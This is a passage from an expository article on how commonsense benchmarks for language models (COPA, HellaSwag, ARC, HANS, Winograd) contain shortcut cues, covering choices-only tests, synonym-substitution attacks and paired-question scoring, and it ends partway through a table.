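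To make the cues useless, five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for each training question that makes the wrong alternative correct. In one original question, a woman hums to herself, and the correct cause is that she was in a good mood, not that she was nervous. In the new version, she trembles, and the correct cause is that she was nervous. Every alternative in the resulting set, *Balanced COPA*, is right once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives can predict the answer by itself.

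| Model | Training questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

After training on all 1,000 balanced questions, BERT did equally well on both groups, mostly because its score on the easy questions fell by nine points. Its score on the hard questions rose by 2.5 points, which is no more than the variation between training runs. With 500 balanced questions, a four-point gap between the groups remained, so the amount of training data may also matter.

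BERT's drop in accuracy on the easy questions is good evidence that it had been relying on the cues. If those questions were simply easier to reason about, BERT should have kept its advantage on them after the cues stopped working in training. But it still got about three quarters of all the questions right, so it didn't need the cues for everything.

A model can still use word associations between the premise and the alternatives to answer the hard questions. An older system that only measures how often words in the premise and the alternatives occur together got 69.0% of the hard questions right, not far behind BERT. Balancing has a similar limit, because a model could instead learn that "trembled" goes with "nervous" and "hummed" with "good mood".

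The mirrored questions are slightly harder for people, who answered 97% of a sample correctly, compared with 100% for the originals. Some of them depend on one easily missed word. For example, receiving a package leads to curiosity, while receiving *someone's* package leads to a trip to the post office.

Even questions that ask for an explanation can have cues of this kind. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues examined the Commonsense Explanation dataset in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021). Each question presents a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and asks which of three reasons shows why it makes no sense. A large version of RoBERTa, trained and tested on the reasons alone, chose correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The most predictive word was "not". A reason why something is impossible often contains a negation, so a model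 can pick out the right explanation by its form.

### Answer priors in larger models

RoBERTa learned COPA's cues from COPA's own training questions, but a general language model has answer priors even if it has never trained on the benchmark. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured these priors directly in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, an earlier version of the paper with the question about Tracy's field trip. They had a 7-billion-parameter model score each option with and without the question.

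Their four benchmarks include PIQA, in which the model chooses which of two methods achieves a practical goal, and WinoGrande, a large collection of questions in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The last column below, calculated from their results, is the model's gain over chance without the question divided by its gain over chance with it.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | With question | Share of the gain |
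|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50.0% | 71.6% | 78.7% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 51.9% | 70.6% | 59% |
| SocialIQA | 33.3% | 36.2% | 48.5% | 19% |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.6% | 59.7% | 6% |

The low figures probably reflect the design of those datasets. WinoGrande's options are bare nouns such as "house", which leave a model almost nothing to judge. Some of SocialIQA's wrong options are right answers to other questions, so they read like right answers.

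PIQA's options are much longer. One suggests drawing ghost faces on empty milk bottles and putting a candle in each. Without seeing the question, a reader can judge whether that would work and perhaps guess that the goal is a Halloween lantern. Some of the 71.6% may therefore come from the physical common sense that PIQA is meant to test.

Larger models were better at answering from the options alone. On HellaSwag, choices-only accuracy rose from 26.9% for a model with 44 million parameters to 51.9% for the one with 7 billion. Li and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by the difference between its two scores. That difference also grew on HellaSwag, from 2.7 points to 18.7, so the larger models also made better use of the openings.

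### What is wrong with HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag to be hard for machines after BERT scored over 86% on its predecessor, SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. In one HellaSwag question, a woman is chasing a dog around to give it a bath, and the best ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. To choose it, a reader has to connect the escape to the dog not wanting a bath. Before HellaSwag existed, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* had reported a test on SWAG that used only the endings.

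In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions for errors, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of people. It found grammatical errors or typos among the wrong endings in 68.6% of the questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings. In 85.1% of questions, it found utterly implausible wording in a wrong ending, such as a recommendation to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Another 8% of questions had more than one acceptable answer. Much of the problem arises because people wrote the right endings, while a 2018 language model, far weaker than current ones, wrote the wrong ones.

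Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the openings and compared each model's answers question by question. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. The table shows details for two of the models.

| Answers with and without the opening | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same option, right | 43% | 60% |
| Same option, wrong | 26% | 12% |
| Right only with the opening | 19% | 24% |
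| Right only without it | 4% | 2% |
| Two different wrong options | 7% | 3% |

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the opening plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. This conclusion is too strong for the answers that were right both with and without the opening, because a person who understood every opening perfectly would also agree with the choices-only answer whenever it was right.

The wrong answers are better evidence. When Llama was wrong both times, it chose the same wrong ending about four times in five, whereas two random picks from the three wrong endings would match only a third of the time. On those questions, the model seems to have favored one ending regardless of the opening. This happened on 26% of the questions for Llama and 12% for the much larger Qwen.

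All ten models in the comparison got the same 18% of questions right without the opening. If their successes had been independent, all ten would have been right on about four questions in the whole set, given their individual scores. The clues to those answers are therefore in the questions and not specific to one model. Memorised test questions are an unlikely cause, because the models also repeated their wrong answers.

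Correcting a benchmark's language errors may not stop models from answering correctly without the question. On PIQA, Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it. On the English part of Global PIQA, a manually corrected set with fewer language errors, it scored 84.6% and 79.7%. Seeing the question made less difference on the corrected set, though that part has only 100 questions. On WinoGrande, Gemma scored 49.8% from the choices alone, which is about chance.

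### How models answer without a question

Models can succeed without seeing the question even on carefully written exams, where typos and odd wording can't explain the result. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the answer options from HellaSwag and two exam datasets, ARC (school science) and MMLU (57 academic subjects). The models saw a few solved examples in the prompt but had no other training for the task. They beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 got 58.5% right, 33 points above the baseline.

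Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for this, beginning with memorisation. A model that had memorised a test question might remember that its answer was (C). They gave the models the question with the options left blank, with no options, or with the right answer printed beside all four letters. In each case, a model would have to guess the letter unless it remembered it. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, but the test would not detect a model that had seen the same questions with the options in another order.

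Their next test was whether individual options give themselves away. A model might expect an option containing "always" to be wrong, for example. They showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. To compare these judgements with a choice among four options, they used this rule, where *m* is the number of options the model marked as true:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}1/4 & \text{if }m=0\\ 0 & \text{if }m>0\text{ and the right option is not marked}\\ 1/m & \text{if the right option is marked}\end{cases}$$

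A model that marks two options, one of them right, scores 1/2, which is what it would average by guessing between them. A model that marks options at random scores 1/4 on average however many it marks, because the right option is among *m* of the four with probability *m*/4 and then earns 1/*m*.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they saw the options one at a time than when they saw them all together, so they must also have used relations between the options, such as one even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the three models that Balepur and colleagues compared did better with one ending at a time. This fits what Chizhov and colleagues found, since a badly written ending looks wrong on its own.

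To test the last explanation, that a model works out the missing question, Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the choices-only prompt. When they replaced the model's question with a random one from the test set, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the guessed questions contained useful information.

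They then read 50 of the cases in which LLaMA-2 got an ARC question right this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 18 of those 43 guesses (42%) had the same meaning as the original question. Recovering the question therefore can't explain the other 32 correct answers.

### Newer models and their reasoning traces

Written reasoning is another way to see how models choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right when it saw only the options. Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy without the question in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 25 when the models also had the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped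 only slightly.

They then read 180 *reasoning traces*, or chains of thought, from three models answering ARC questions without the question. Half of the traces led to a right answer. They found these strategies:

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | It is universally true that living things need energy to survive |
| Eliminating options | Rabbits eat plants, so an option in which they eat mice must be wrong |
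| Finding patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number, so it is probably right |
| Contradicting itself | The trace calls a definite prediction impossible, then the model picks (D) |

In one trace, the model starts from the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. It considers several ways one of them could be the odd one out, correctly picks a question about renewable resources as the most likely, and chooses trees. A model that does this answers without the wording of the question but still uses the knowledge that the question tests.

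Among ARC traces that guessed a question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the successful traces and 9% of the unsuccessful ones. A correct guess nearly always leads to the right answer, so we would expect this difference even if guessing the question is no better than the other strategies. Balepur and colleagues ran a regression on the ARC traces and found no detectable relation between guessing a question and success.

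In the same regression, using shallow cues was associated with roughly half the odds of a right answer. The main text also lists self-contradiction as a predictor of failure, but its p-value in the appendix is 0.067, above the paper's threshold of 0.05. No strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU, so the evidence linking shallow cues to failure comes from one dataset.

Reading a trace can help repair a question. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced it with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. The model then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.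 This is a single example, and it doesn't show that the model needed the kitchen cue when it could read the question.

All of this assumes that the traces reflect how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on them:

- The models usually kept the same answer when they reasoned first as when they answered at once.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
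- The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right option or inserting "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

A plausible story invented to justify an answer would pass the first two checks because it would also agree with that answer. The alterations are a better test, but they are easy to notice. A model that mentions a banana listed among scientific purposes might still fail to mention a slight preference for options containing "a". Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the traces as soft evidence.

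### Counting and removing shortcuts

If some choices-only successes involve real knowledge, choices-only accuracy overstates how many questions have a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question as flawed only if strong models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the original. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Choosing the can because soda is the only drink counts as a shortcut, but choosing it after guessing that the question is about recycling does not.

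GPT-5 judged whether two questions matched, and it agreed with human judgements 82% of the time. But the rule still counts some answers based on relevant knowledge as shortcuts. For example, a model may use the fact that rabbits don't eat mice to reject an option and reach the answer without ever working out the question.

Results from later models suggest that deleting questions a model can answer from the options alone, a remedy similar to HellaSwag's adversarial filtering, doesn't protect a test for long. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 exam questions for Ukrainian judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, which is below chance, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

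Ovcharov also checked whether such scores come from a habit of choosing certain letters. He put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the options' content, its accuracy for each position equals how often it chooses that position, so its four accuracies add up to 1 however strongly it prefers one letter. GPT-5.6's added up to 2.0, so it was using the content. A letter preference did explain the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In the original order, it scored 29.2% without the question only because it answered (A) 92% of the time and (A) was the most common right answer.

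The format of the options made a bigger difference than filtering. Another set of law questions has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Without the question, models scored at chance on these, as they do on WinoGrande's bare nouns. Commonsense questions often need fuller options, which are harder to write without giving away the answer. Rewriting options can also introduce flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has new wrong options written by a language model. *BenchMarker* reports that these lowered accuracy, but that some were implausible and others were also correct.

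### Does the model use the cue when it has the question?

A model that picks the correct answer from the choices alone can reach it without the question, but it may still use the question when it has it.

Some results suggest that models also use these shortcuts when they see the full question. BERT lost its advantage on the easy COPA questions when it was trained on data in which the cues no longer predicted the answer, and Llama 3.2 chose the same wrong HellaSwag endings with the opening as without it. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so their scores on the full questions may depend heavily on the options. The difference between the two scores grew when the models reasoned before answering.

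Other results suggest that models use the question when they have it. On ARC and MMLU, the 12 newer models did much better with the question than without it. Balepur and colleagues also read the traces for the same questions with the full input. Shallow cues still appeared, but usually as a check on an answer the model had already worked out. For a question about a turtle's speed, for instance, the trace included a remark that some options were too fast. These traces could be incomplete in the same ways as the choices-only ones.

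A low choices-only score doesn't rule out shortcuts either. A model could answer every question by picking the option that repeats a word from the story or uses a synonym, such as "rain" for "downpour." It would still score at chance on the options alone, because it would have no story to match them against.

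## Tests that change synonyms and shared words

Researchers can test whether a model matches words between a story and the answer options by rewording the story in two opposite ways without changing its meaning.

One test changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the right answer should stay the same. In Lena's question, "the rain had soaked them" could become "the rain had drenched them". A model that fails this test depends on particular words. Another test keeps the shared words but changes the meaning, so the right answer should change. For example, Lena could watch the downpour from her living room. A model that fails this test relies on shared words even when they point to the wrong answer.

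### When shared words point to the wrong answer

The best-known test of the second kind is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Models can use lexical overlap as a shortcut in this task as well as in commonsense questions, which HANS doesn't include.

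"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. The same rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn this rule from MNLI, a standard training set. They counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could get those right with another shortcut.

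HANS tests the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. McCoy and colleagues also avoided sentences like "The book read the student", which a model could reject as implausible without using the premise.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule worked. When it didn't, most scores were below 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would give 50%, so scores this low are strong evidence of a systematic rule.

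The pairs are also hard for crowd workers, who got 76% right, compared with 97% for linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, so they were probably not relying on word overlap.

Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, largely fixed the problem. However, some models may have learned a new shortcut. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that do imply their hypothesis out of the added pairs. BERT then got every one of these sentences wrong, possibly because it had learned that passive premises never imply their hypothesis.

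Training on very little data does not prevent the shortcut. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained RoBERTa on 16 MNLI examples per label, phrased as fill-in-the-blank prompts. It got 98.7% of HANS pairs right when word overlap pointed to the correct answer, but only 7.4% when overlap was misleading. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, gets 9.5% right on the pairs where the broad overlap rule misleads, and about 55% with the best method for removing shortcuts, though results varied widely between training runs.

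Overlap seems to matter less for stronger models. *JustLogic* (2025) tests deductive reasoning by having models judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. True and false statements always repeat a proposition from the paragraph, while uncertain ones don't. A rule based only on this overlap scores 71.8%, more than GPT-4o's 65.6%. On the questions the rule gets wrong, GPT-4o scores 10.5 points lower than overall, while GPT-5.5 drops by only 5.6 points, from 88.8% to 83.2%. Even that drop may not come from the shortcut, because those questions could be harder for other reasons.

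### COPA with its words shuffled

Kavumba and colleagues also tested for word matching in COPA by scrambling the word order of the alternatives. In one question, a host cancels a party, and the correct cause, that she was certain she had the flu, becomes "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It averaged 59.6% in the earlier choices-only test, so the premise probably helped a good deal even when the alternatives were scrambled.

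Kavumba and colleagues conclude that 78% of COPA's questions contain superficial cues linking the premise to the alternatives. This is too high even on their own assumptions, because some of the right answers would be lucky guesses. If RoBERTa used a cue on a share *s* of the questions and guessed on the rest, then:

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=0.78\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=0.56$$

Some of the 56% may not be shortcuts either. Scrambling removes grammar but keeps words like "certain" and "flu", so a person could probably still work out why the party was called off. The test shows that RoBERTa often doesn't need word order, but the model could still be using knowledge about causes.

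They then divided the test questions by whether most of their models had solved the scrambled version. With normal word order, a RoBERTa model trained on 100 examples answered 87.9% of the solved group correctly and 54.2% of the others. This gap is consistent with the model relying on word matching, but similar models had already failed the questions in the second group, so those questions may be harder.

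### Searching for a synonym that changes the answer

The first kind of edit, which keeps the meaning, is easy to automate. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a program that searches for synonyms that make a model change its answer. It sees only the model's answers and confidence scores, and works as follows:

1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. It skips words like "the".
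2. *Find substitutes.* For the most important word, it takes up to 50 of the closest words from a collection of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and the minimum is 0.7.
3. *Filter them.* It keeps substitutes with the same part of speech and checks that the whole sentence stays similar in meaning.
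4. *Try them.* If any substitute changes the answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) used TextFooler to test RoBERTa and COMET(BART), a language model with extra training on a commonsense knowledge graph. They set a stricter minimum word similarity of 0.9. The tasks were CommonsenseQA, PIQA, the harder questions from ARC, and ARCT, in which the model must choose which of two unstated assumptions connects a given reason to a claim.

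In one ARC question, Ira carries out an experiment but puts off recording his observations. RoBERTa correctly answered that this would harm "the ability to write a valid report". TextFooler then replaced "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option about following directions, and RoBERTa switched to that option. The change is irrelevant to Ira's mistake. However, all four options originally began with "the ability to", so the edit also made one of them stand out. That difference, rather than the word "capacity" itself, may have caused the switch.

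The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy and the share of original accuracy that each model lost. For the partial input, Branco and colleagues removed the reason from ARCT, the goal from PIQA, and the question from the other two tasks, then retrained the model.

| Task | Chance | Full input | Partial input | After attack | Loss, RoBERTa | Loss, COMET(BART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 31.3% |
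| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 47.6% | 42.7% | 35.5% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 15.7% | 63.9% | 74.7% |

ARC looks the most fragile by relative loss, partly because its scores started low. In absolute terms, both models lost the most on PIQA, about 50 points each.

Branco and colleagues argue that shortcuts explain both the fragility and the high partial-input scores. PIQA and CommonsenseQA fit this account. RoBERTa scored nearly as well on PIQA without the goal, and it lost much of its accuracy there under attack. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA depended on the question and fell the least under attack. ARC fits less well, because RoBERTa scored at chance without the question but still lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy under attack. Clues in the options alone can't explain that fragility. Length may also matter, since CommonsenseQA's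 options are often only a word or two, which gives TextFooler fewer words to replace.

They also checked whether the models could have memorised the test questions. They searched the training texts for word sequences from each test set and found matches for 13.2% of PIQA questions, 5.1% of CommonsenseQA, 1.2% of ARC and none of ARCT. Removing the matching questions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. RoBERTa did score 71.4% on the matching ARC questions, but there were only about 14 of them.

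Finally, they trained RoBERTa on one task and tested it on the others. If a model has learned only the quirks of one dataset, that training should not help it on the other tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on ARCT | Tested on ARC | Tested on PIQA | Tested on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 83.1% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| ARC | 58.9% | 43.5% | 62.7% | 34.3% |
| PIQA | 59.7% | 23.0% | 79.5% | 55.2% |
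| CommonsenseQA | 62.7% | 38.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

Training on CommonsenseQA transferred best, which supports the view that the dataset has fewer quirks. But training on PIQA gave 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, far above the 20% expected from guessing. So a model that learned many shortcuts from PIQA can still have learned something more general. This more general skill could also be a shortcut, because matching synonyms would help on all four tasks.

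### False alarms

A changed answer counts against a model only if the right answer stayed the same, and automatic word substitutions often change the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review, where TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model that switches its rating from positive to negative after this edit is responding correctly to the new meaning.

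Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. With stricter similarity limits and a grammar checker, the average rose to about 4, and the share of successful attacks fell from over 80% to under 20%. Many of the original successes therefore depended on loose checks of meaning and grammar.

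The stricter limits were 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Branco and colleagues used 0.9 for both, so some of their edits may have changed the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four other widely used methods of choosing substitutes produce many that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

Searching for edits that make a model fail can favor edits that change the meaning, because those are more likely to change the answer. *Double Perturbation* (2021) tested synonym swaps on sentences that express an opinion. People gave the same verdict before and after the swap for 85% of the original sentences, but only 71% of the altered sentences that a search had found.

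A search also finds worst cases even when every substitute is valid. Suppose a model changes its answer for only one valid swap in 100, and a program tries 100 independent swaps on each question. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

The program would succeed on 63% of questions even though the model withstands 99% of swaps. This is also why RoBERTa could score 30.6% on PIQA, below the 50% expected from guessing. The score reflects how often a search can find a damaging edit, so it doesn't show how often RoBERTa fails under ordinary rewording.

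### Rewording without a search

Editing every question in the same way avoids picking out the worst cases. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) made seven kinds of edits to 285 Winograd sentences without changing the right answers. Some edits changed the tense or inserted an adverb, and others replaced the two people or things the pronoun could refer to with synonyms or new names.

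They measured accuracy and *stability*, the share of edited sentences for which a model gives the same answer as before. These are the results for the synonym and name replacements:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 57.5% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 89.1% | 96.1% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Word-association baseline | 54.4% | 51.9% | 100% |

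Without extra training, RoBERTa often changed its answer, but training on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions made its answers as stable as people's. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether this counts as better reasoning, since people give stable answers without such training.

The word-association baseline picks the candidate that most often appears with the key words of the sentence. It is hardly better than guessing, yet it has the highest stability, at 100%. That figure can't be exactly right if the baseline's accuracy changed, but its two accuracy figures differ by only about seven answers. Because a bad method can be perfectly consistent, stability alone is very weak evidence of reasoning.

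*WinoWhat* (2025) similarly tested models on paraphrased WinoGrande questions. Every model, including the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, did worse on the paraphrases for every type of common sense in the set. The paper suggests that the models rely on quirks of the dataset or on memorised questions. All of these models are much weaker than current ones, so their scores don't reliably show how often a current model would fail.

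### Scoring meanings instead of wordings

A system can also be designed to be robust to synonyms. *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces one called SEQA. It uses GPT-2 to generate 500 answers and checks which option they resemble most, instead of measuring the probability GPT-2 assigns to each option's exact wording.

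A second model turns each written answer *S* and each option *A* into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The option's score is:

$$\text{score}(A)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(S_i,A)-1}{T}\right)$$

Here *K* is the number of written answers, and *T*, set at 0.1, controls how quickly an answer's vote shrinks as its similarity falls. An answer with a similarity of 1 counts as a full vote, one with 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with 0.5 counts as less than 0.01. In one COPA question, a car runs out of gas. The written answer "I had to park on a dead end road" gave 0.161 of a vote to the driver being stranded and only 0.008 to the driver picking up a hitchhiker.

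Niu and colleagues then used TextFooler to replace words in the correct options each system had chosen. In the table, CGA is their name for Bosselut and colleagues' method of scoring answers through generated inferences.

| System | COPA before | COPA after | SocialIQA before | SocialIQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, scoring the wording | 73.6% | 4.6% | 46.0% | 16.2% |
| CGA | 72.2% | 4.8% | 45.4% | 18.4% |
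| SEQA | 79.4% | 59.0% | 47.5% | 38.2% |

SEQA was also more consistent on rewordings that were not selected as worst cases. Niu and colleagues reworded the options by translating them into other languages and back, and SEQA ranked the new wordings closer together than any other system did.

SEQA's robustness doesn't show where its answers come from. If GPT-2 generates "Alex will be happy" in response to the singing children, SEQA can match this to "joy" or "delight" equally well, whether GPT-2 inferred the happiness or generated a common answer.

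The similarity model may also do some of the reasoning. Connecting parking on a dead-end road with being stranded, for example, takes some knowledge of cars, since the two aren't synonyms. Niu and colleagues used a similarity model trained on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Chen, Ravi and Shwartz (2023), in *CASE*, ran SEQA with a similarity model that lacked this training, SEQA scored only 55.8% on COPA's development questions.

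### Separating synonymy from inference

Replacing a word with a synonym cannot reveal whether a model relies on matching synonyms. A model that only matches synonyms, but does so well, will accept "delight" as readily as "joy" because both match "happy". Failing the test also doesn't show that a model can't infer, since the new word may be rarer than the original, as "U.S. of A." is.

Synonyms may also be easier for models to handle than questions that need commonsense knowledge. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, sorted questions about short texts by what a reader needs to answer them. In one standard question set, those that need commonsense knowledge made up about a quarter of the questions that BERT and similar models got right, and about half of the questions they got wrong.

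A sharper test replaces the correct option with one that is equally correct but isn't a synonym of the obvious inference, and adds a wrong option that restates the context. The Alex question, in which COMET inferred "happy" and the correct option was "joy", can illustrate both changes. In these constructed versions, Alex notices children singing at the playground, and the question is what will happen to Alex as a result.

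| Version | Correct option | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | joy | hurt the children; tell the children to stop |
| Synonym | delight | hurt the children; tell the children to stop |
| New consequence | stay a little longer than planned | hurt the children; tell the children to stop |
| Restated context | stay a little longer than planned | hear children singing at the playground; tell the children to stop |

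"Stay a little longer than planned" follows if Alex enjoys the singing, but it isn't a synonym for "happy" and shares no words with the story that would give the answer away. An option such as "listen to the music" would be worse because "music" is associated with "singing". The option that restates the context is wrong because hearing the children is something that has already happened rather than a result.

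Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions, each in these four versions, and gets the following numbers of correct answers (all invented). Guessing would give about 33.

| | Original | Synonym | New consequence | Restated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 89 | 87 | 86 |
| Model B | 90 | 89 | 45 | 43 |
| Model C | 90 | 88 | 86 | 20 |
| Model D | 90 | 62 | 85 | 84 |
| People | 96 | 95 | 94 | 94 |

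*Model A* does well throughout, as we would expect if it infers consequences. But it might also do well by elimination, since hurting children is an unlikely answer to most questions. We could test this by giving the model the new options without the story.

*Model B* passes the synonym swap but fails when no synonym is available. If it can infer the new consequence in a share *i* of the questions and guesses among the three options in the rest, then *i* + (1 − *i*)/3 = 0.45, so *i* is about 0.18. Most of its original successes therefore seem to depend on a synonym. But it may have inferred that Alex was happy and then failed to infer that Alex would stay longer. To reduce this problem, the researcher could ask people how directly each answer follows and keep only questions where the old and new answers follow about equally directly.

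*Model C* does well on the items with new consequences but scores well below chance when an option repeats the story. As with HANS, a score this low suggests that the overlap leads the model to choose that option. The researcher should check whether most of its wrong answers are the restated option.

Model D struggles only with the synonyms. It can reach answers that aren't synonyms, so it is probably sensitive to unusual wording. A researcher who used only a synonym test would rate it below Model B, even though Model D is probably better at inference.

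People do about equally well on every version. If they did much worse on one, its questions would be flawed, and the models' scores on it would mean little.

The researcher should also compare each model's answers to the same question across versions. Model B's fall from 90 to 45 correct answers could mean that 46 answers changed from right to wrong and one changed from wrong to right, which would be very unlikely by chance. A fall from 90 to 87 could easily be chance.

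People will probably have to write many of these questions themselves. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used a language model to rewrite sentence pairs and a second model to check the results. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were like the difficult HANS pairs, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

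## Paired questions and questions with a misleading cue

The four versions of the Alex question have the same story but different answer options. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, the two options stay the same, and a small change to the sentence, such as replacing "big" with "small" in the trophy and suitcase pair, reverses the right answer.

A model that always picks the trophy, perhaps because it favours whatever the sentence mentions first, gets only one twin right. Relying on any other cue that the twins share has the same result, so the designer doesn't need a list of possible shortcuts. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, explain that the original plan was to ask one randomly chosen twin from each pair. A model with a fixed preference would then average 50%.

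A model can still answer both questions in a pair correctly by using a cue that depends on the changed word. In one Winograd pair, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. "Repaired" goes with roofs and "removed" with fallen trees, so a model can match the words without working out what happened.

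### Giving credit only for both twins

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, propose a *group score*, which gives a group of related questions the lowest score that the model gets on any of them:

$$\text{group score}(x_i)=\min_j f(x_{ij})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a group, *x<sub>ij</sub>* is one of its questions, and *f* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A twin pair therefore earns a point only if the model gets both sentences right. A model that guesses on each sentence separately gets both right with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so chance accuracy falls from 50% to 25%.

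The table shows the expected results for five invented models on 100 pairs.

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first-named candidate | 100 | 0 |
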